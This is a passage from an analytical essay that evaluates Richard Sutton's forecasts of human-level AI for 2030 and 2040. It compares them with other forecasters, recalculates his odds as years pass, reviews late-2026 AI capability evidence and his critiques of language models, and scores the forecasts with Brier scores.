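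Legg still gives a 50 percent chance by 2028, but for "minimal AGI", which is easier to reach than full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines it as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expects full AGI three to six years later, which would be in the early 2030s. Full AGI includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and is the closer match for Sutton's event.

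Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed his estimate far more often than Sutton. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his colleague Eli Lifland reports that Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2029 in 2021, 2027 at the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland complains that newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median, which exaggerated how far he had pushed back his forecast.

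Kokotajlo then shortened his timelines again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They wrote the update quickly, and it relies heavily on one new estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

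### How the forecasters arrived at their dates

Sutton never published a calculation linking his odds to the falling cost of computing. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made such a calculation in 2020. She used estimates of the brain's computing power, including Carlsmith's, to estimate how much computation it might take to train a comparable system. Her six assumptions ranged from the computation one brain performs while growing up to all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution. She weighted these assumptions, then projected hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and developers' budgets to estimate the chance that somebody could afford the training run by each year.

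Cotra's median was about 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, partly because she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. Her model is useful because a critic can change one assumption and see how the date changes. However, she still chose the weights by her own judgement, and the model assumes that enough computation will produce transformative AI, which is close to the premise missing from Sutton's slides.

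Polls of experts collect many judgements without requiring anyone to explain their reasoning. Averaging can cancel out individual errors, but not an error that most respondents share.

The newest approach extends trends in what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long the tasks take skilled people. A forecaster picks the task length that would amount to automating a programmer and extends the trend until it reaches that length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, see two big weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows which length is right, or whether any finite length would be enough, and people disagree about whether the rate of growth in task length will increase. The three forecasters have since added other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

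*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates success rates instead. Using more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, it projects that leading models will complete most text-based work tasks with 88–97% success by 2030 if recent trends persist. Success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", so the projection could come true without human-level AI in Sutton's sense.

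### Why 2040 can be early or late

| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Chance by 2030 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Machine passes a demanding Turing test | 2002 | None given | Predicted by 2029 |
| Legg | Roughly human-level AGI | 2009 | Over 50% | About 2027 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 2012–13 | About 28%* | 2040 |
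| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | The same | 2013 | About 19%* | 2050 |
| Sutton | Beings as intelligent as people | January 2015 | 25% | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and cheaper | 2016 | About 16%* | 2061 |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | August 2022 | 15% | 2040 |
| Carmack | AGI | Early 2023 | 60% | Before 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and cheaper | October 2023 | About 16%* | 2047 |
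| Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and cheaper | October 2023 | Under 10% | 2116 |
| Karpathy | Any economically valuable task | October 2025 | None given | About 2035 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | About the end of 2025 | Over 50% | 2028 |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | January 2026 | 50% | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | April–May 2026 | Under 20% | 2050 if this century; otherwise about 2057 |
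| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | None given | 2047 if this century |
| Sutton | Deep understanding of intelligence | July 2026 | 10% (one report) | 2040 |
| Metaculus | First "general AI system" | July 2026 | About 50% | November 2030 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | At least 35–65% | About 2028 |

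(An asterisk marks a straight-line interpolation between the 10% and 50% years.)

Some of the spread arises because the forecasts come from different groups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, many of them worried about catastrophe. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so Sutton's median would be later than most of theirs. It would have been two decades early among the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. People who think AGI is close are also more likely to work on it, attend conferences about it and answer questions about it. Karpathy joked that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with the sceptics'.

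Forecasters can also agree on a year for unrelated reasons. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, and 37% chose faster hardware, but the survey found no relevant correlation between these choices and the dates people gave. In 2022, Cotra and Sutton both had a median of 2040. Rapid progress from training ever larger language models would give Cotra a reason to move her date earlier, but it need not change Sutton's, because he doubts that such models lead to full intelligence.

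People with similar reasoning have also forecast different years. Karpathy, like Sutton, named the lack of continual learning as a major gap in current models, but expected AGI about five years sooner. Legg argued in 2009 that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the main problem was finding the right algorithms. He was encouraged by evidence that the brain uses temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton had developed. Legg's median was more than a decade earlier than Sutton's.

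## Judging the estimates at the end of 2026

Nobody can judge Sutton's estimates right or wrong yet, because 2030 is four years away and 2040 is fourteen. But readers can check whether he revised his figures appropriately as years passed without human-level AI. They can also ask whether human-level AI has already arrived.

### What the passing years do to the figures

In January 2015, Sutton gave a 25% probability of human-level AI by 2030. Part of that 25% was for its arrival between 2015 and 2025. It did not arrive in those years, which ruled out that part of the estimate and left less time for it to arrive by 2030.

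Call the probability already used up *F*. The chance of arrival by 2030, given that it has not happened yet, is then

(25% − *F*) ÷ (100% − *F*).

If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, Sutton's forecast covered 16 years. *F* depends on how he would have spread the 25% over them, which his slides don't show, so it is worth trying two simple assumptions:

- **The yearly chance is steady.** A 25% chance over 16 years works out at about 1.8% a year. By March 2025, 10.2 years had passed, so *F* was 1 − 0.75^(10.2/16), or about 17%. The chance for 2030 should have fallen to about 10%.
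- **The yearly chance rises.** If the cumulative probability grows with the square of the time elapsed, *F* was 25% × (10.2/16)², or about 10%. The chance for 2030 should have fallen to about 17%.

By July 2026, 11.5 years had passed, and *F* was about 19% on the first assumption and 13% on the second. For the 2040 estimate, the formula uses 50% instead of 25%.

| Date | 2030: steady | 2030: rising | 2030: Sutton | 2040: steady | 2040: rising | 2040: Sutton |
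|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Summer 2022 | 14% | 21% | 25% | 43% | 47% | None given |
| March 2025 | 10% | 17% | 25% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| July 2026 | 8% | 14% | 10% | 38% | 43% | 50% |

By repeating 25% in March 2025, Sutton in effect raised his near-term odds. A 25% chance over the remaining 5.8 years requires a yearly chance of about 4.8%, more than twice the 1.8% he started with. In 2022 he had said that the odds rise as computing gets cheaper, but the second assumption already allows for a rise and still gives only 17%. He may have had another reason for optimism, but it seems more likely that he was repeating a familiar number without recalculating it.

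The 10% reported in July 2026, which rests on one article, is about what the 2015 forecast implies by then, so no bad news is needed to explain it. (If "by 2030" meant the start of the year, the range would be 6% to 12%, which also includes 10%.) But if Sutton reconsidered the question in March 2025 and still arrived at 25%, sixteen uneventful months would have lowered his estimate only to about 20%, so he must also have become more pessimistic.

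Sutton's 2015 figures implied a 33% chance that human-level AI would arrive during the 2030s if it had not arrived by 2030. The July 2026 figures imply 44%, so if Jin's report is right, Sutton has become more optimistic about the 2030s. His estimate for 2040 looks unchanged, but he should have lowered it to around 40% to stay consistent with his 2015 view of that decade.

### What AI could do in late 2026

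All of this assumes that human-level AI has not arrived, which was obvious in 2015 and is less obvious now.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is one measure of AI progress. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028.

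A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the earlier tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the people timed on them, like new hires, lacked the background knowledge of someone already in the job. The models also did worse on messier tasks. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

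Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work grew just as fast, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizons grew much more slowly between June and October.

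Progress in mathematics is harder to dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes the result, which came with a computer-checked proof. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a separate refutation, and one of Anthropic's internal models found its core algorithm with no human input. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved in November, also with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

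AI systems have also become good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt while using experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

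That result has limits. There were 24 experts for eight problems, so the best human attempt was typically the best of about three. The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have not accelerated in the same way. The problems were also fixed in advance, so the models did not have to choose one, which is a large part of research.

On that part, models still do worse than people:

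- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and the researchers' own agreement was about 77%.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.
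- METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and did not find a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The companies' own use of AI fits this pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

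### What Sutton thinks is missing

Sutton doubts LLMs because of how they work. His main complaints are about continual learning, goals, and models of the world, which a list of LLM achievements does not directly address.

**Continual learning.** An LLM's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after release. Sutton thinks no amount of earlier training can make up for this, because the world is far more complex than any mind in it, an idea he calls the big world hypothesis. For example, an assistant can't know in advance what its particular user will want, and a worker can't know in advance the habits of a particular company. For the same reason, he told Sequoia Capital that training on synthetic data was "a big mistake", since a simulated world is always much smaller than the real one.

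The usual reply is that models do adapt, by using their context, the text available to them as they work. Patel pointed out in his 2025 interview with Sutton that a model can try one approach to a maths problem, identify it as wrong and start again. Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, accepts that context changes what a model does, but says it leaves the weights unchanged. He concedes that the coding tool Cursor updates some of its models on data from their users. This is a kind of continual learning, but it pools many people's data and can't teach one user's copy something specific.

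Sutton thinks a system needs a goal to be intelligent, and that predicting the next word doesn't count as a goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. He argues that without a goal, there is no right thing for a model to say, so it can't learn from its own experience.

This was a better criticism of the first LLMs than of current ones. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs. When Patel raised this, Sutton agreed that a model could have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics was a special case.

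**Models of the world.** Sutton wants an agent that learns what its actions lead to and uses that knowledge to plan. He thinks LLMs have instead learned to predict what a person would say. In mathematics, as in Go, the system doesn't have to learn the consequences of a move, because the rules determine them. The theorems AI systems produced in 2026 are therefore compatible with his view.

He told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of a system learning a model and then planning with it, though he suspected someone might find a counterexample. MuZero is a good one. This DeepMind program learned to predict the results of its moves in board games and Atari games, and used those predictions to plan. Javed narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the system discovers for itself, which is easier to defend.

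TasteVal is harder to reconcile with Sutton's view than the theorems are. A model cannot derive the result of a machine learning experiment from a set of rules. It has to guess, see the result and choose the next experiment accordingly, and Opus 5.5 did this more efficiently than the experts. Sutton could correctly answer that the model does not retain what it learned after the run ends, but that is a narrower limitation than being unable to learn from experience.

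Sutton gave no method for his estimate that language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", and the figure doesn't measure how much of the work toward human-level AI is done. It also describes skill with language, while the systems of late 2026 can run experiments and write software.

### The Alberta Plan and OaK

Sutton's approach to the rest begins with the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme he and his colleagues set out in 2022. He considers the second step, continual deep learning, almost the most important, because an agent that can keep learning can also keep its model of the world up to date.

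The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network learned before. Sutton calls it "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. The first is to give each weight its own learning rate and have the network learn those rates too. Most weights would then barely change with each new example, which would protect old knowledge. The second is to keep adding new units with random weights so that the network can keep learning. Sutton and his colleagues published an algorithm that does this, called continual backprop, in *Nature*.

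The second half of the plan is about abstraction. A person planning a trip thinks about taking a flight, not about each leg movement. Sutton's design for an agent that can plan like this is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that lasts for some time and achieves something, such as getting to the airport. The knowledge is a model of what each option leads to.

In Hu's description of the design, the agent sets its own subproblems. It picks out important features of its situation, learns an option for bringing each one about, and plans in large steps from one option to the next. The designers don't tell it which features or options to use, in keeping with Sutton's view that people should build in only general principles.

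Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he hoped to achieve much better continual deep learning "in the next couple years", and that he had "a vision and inklings" for the whole plan. If continual deep learning takes until 2028, he would have about two years left to work on abstraction and scale everything up to human level. A 10% chance by 2030 is therefore easier to believe than 25% if human-level AI comes from his own plan.

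### Whether LLMs could get there first

Human-level AI might not come from the methods Sutton favors. Since the interview, Patel has argued that LLMs may reach AGI first, and that the successors they build will follow Sutton's ideas. In the interview, he suggested that an LLM could be the starting point for learning from experience, because what it has learned from people lets it get some answers right, and training can build on those.

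Sutton admitted that nothing in principle rules this out. But he objected, citing the bitter lesson, that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. Javed added that a new kind of system would perform worse at first, and he thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that.

These worries are reasonable, but they are about how organisations behave, and the laboratories could prove him wrong, as they are already moving from imitating people towards reinforcement learning. Sutton also told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

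If Patel is right, Sutton could be correct about what LLMs lack and still be too pessimistic about the date. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could work on catastrophic forgetting or on OaK even if it weren't intelligent in Sutton's sense. His forecast would then depend partly on how good LLMs become at research, and the evidence from 2026 should make him more optimistic. LLMs' weak results on choosing research questions are the best reason to doubt that they will be able to do this work soon.

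### How the answer depends on the criterion

If the criterion is performance on intellectual work, AI is close to human level, but "not yet" is still the better answer. It already outperforms almost everyone on some of the hardest tasks, but it is less reliable on messy work and worse at deciding what is worth doing. At the current rate of improvement, 10% by 2030 looks much too low, and 25% looks low as well.

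If the criterion is everything people can do, including physical skill, AI is further away. None of the tests and theorems above involve bodies. Sutton gives physical skill a lot of weight. He told Patel that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Jin reports that one milestone Sutton is waiting for is a robot with general skills that understands something after experiencing it once.

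By Sutton's own criterion, an understanding of intelligence, human-level AI has clearly not arrived. He considers LLMs a poor way to do science because nobody really knows what was in their training data, so nobody can tell why they get an answer right. By this standard 10% is a defensible estimate, and the main way it could be wrong is if AI systems speed up the research.

Sutton's criterion requires *people* to have the understanding, which complicates the judgment if AI systems do most of that research. If an AI worked out the principles and built a successor that no person could explain, the criterion would not be met, even though the machine existed.

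### Scoring the forecasts

Once the date has passed and people agree on whether the event happened, they can score the forecast. The usual method is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Forecast | Score if it has not arrived | Score if it has |
|---|---|---|
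| 25% by 2030 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 10% by 2030 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% by 2040 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 10% forecast will get a slightly better Brier score than Sutton's 25% if human-level AI does not arrive by 2030, and a much worse one if it does. Its expected score is better if the true chance is below 17.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. Sutton's 50% for 2040 will score 0.25 whatever happens, so that score can't be used to assess his judgement.

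Each of the first two rows should be compared with what other people said about the same event at the time. Comparing them with each other as rival forecasts would be unfair because Sutton gave the 25% in 2015 and the 10% more than eleven years later, when he knew much more and had a shorter period left to forecast.

Even then, one outcome can't show whether Sutton is well calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster's 25% predictions come true about a quarter of the time, which can only be checked over many predictions. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, that would favour a forecaster who said 10% over one who said 25% by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 90% and 75% respectively. An arrival would favour the 25% forecaster by 2.5 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still far from conclusive.

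Reliably distinguishing a 25% chance from a 10% chance would take dozens of separate forecasts. Out of 40 events, about ten should happen if 25% is right and about four if 10% is. Sutton has made only a few dated predictions, and his projection for computer Go, which was nine years too late, didn't include a probability. His estimates for 2030 and 2040 aren't independent tests either, because if human-level AI arrives by 2030, it will also have arrived by 2040.
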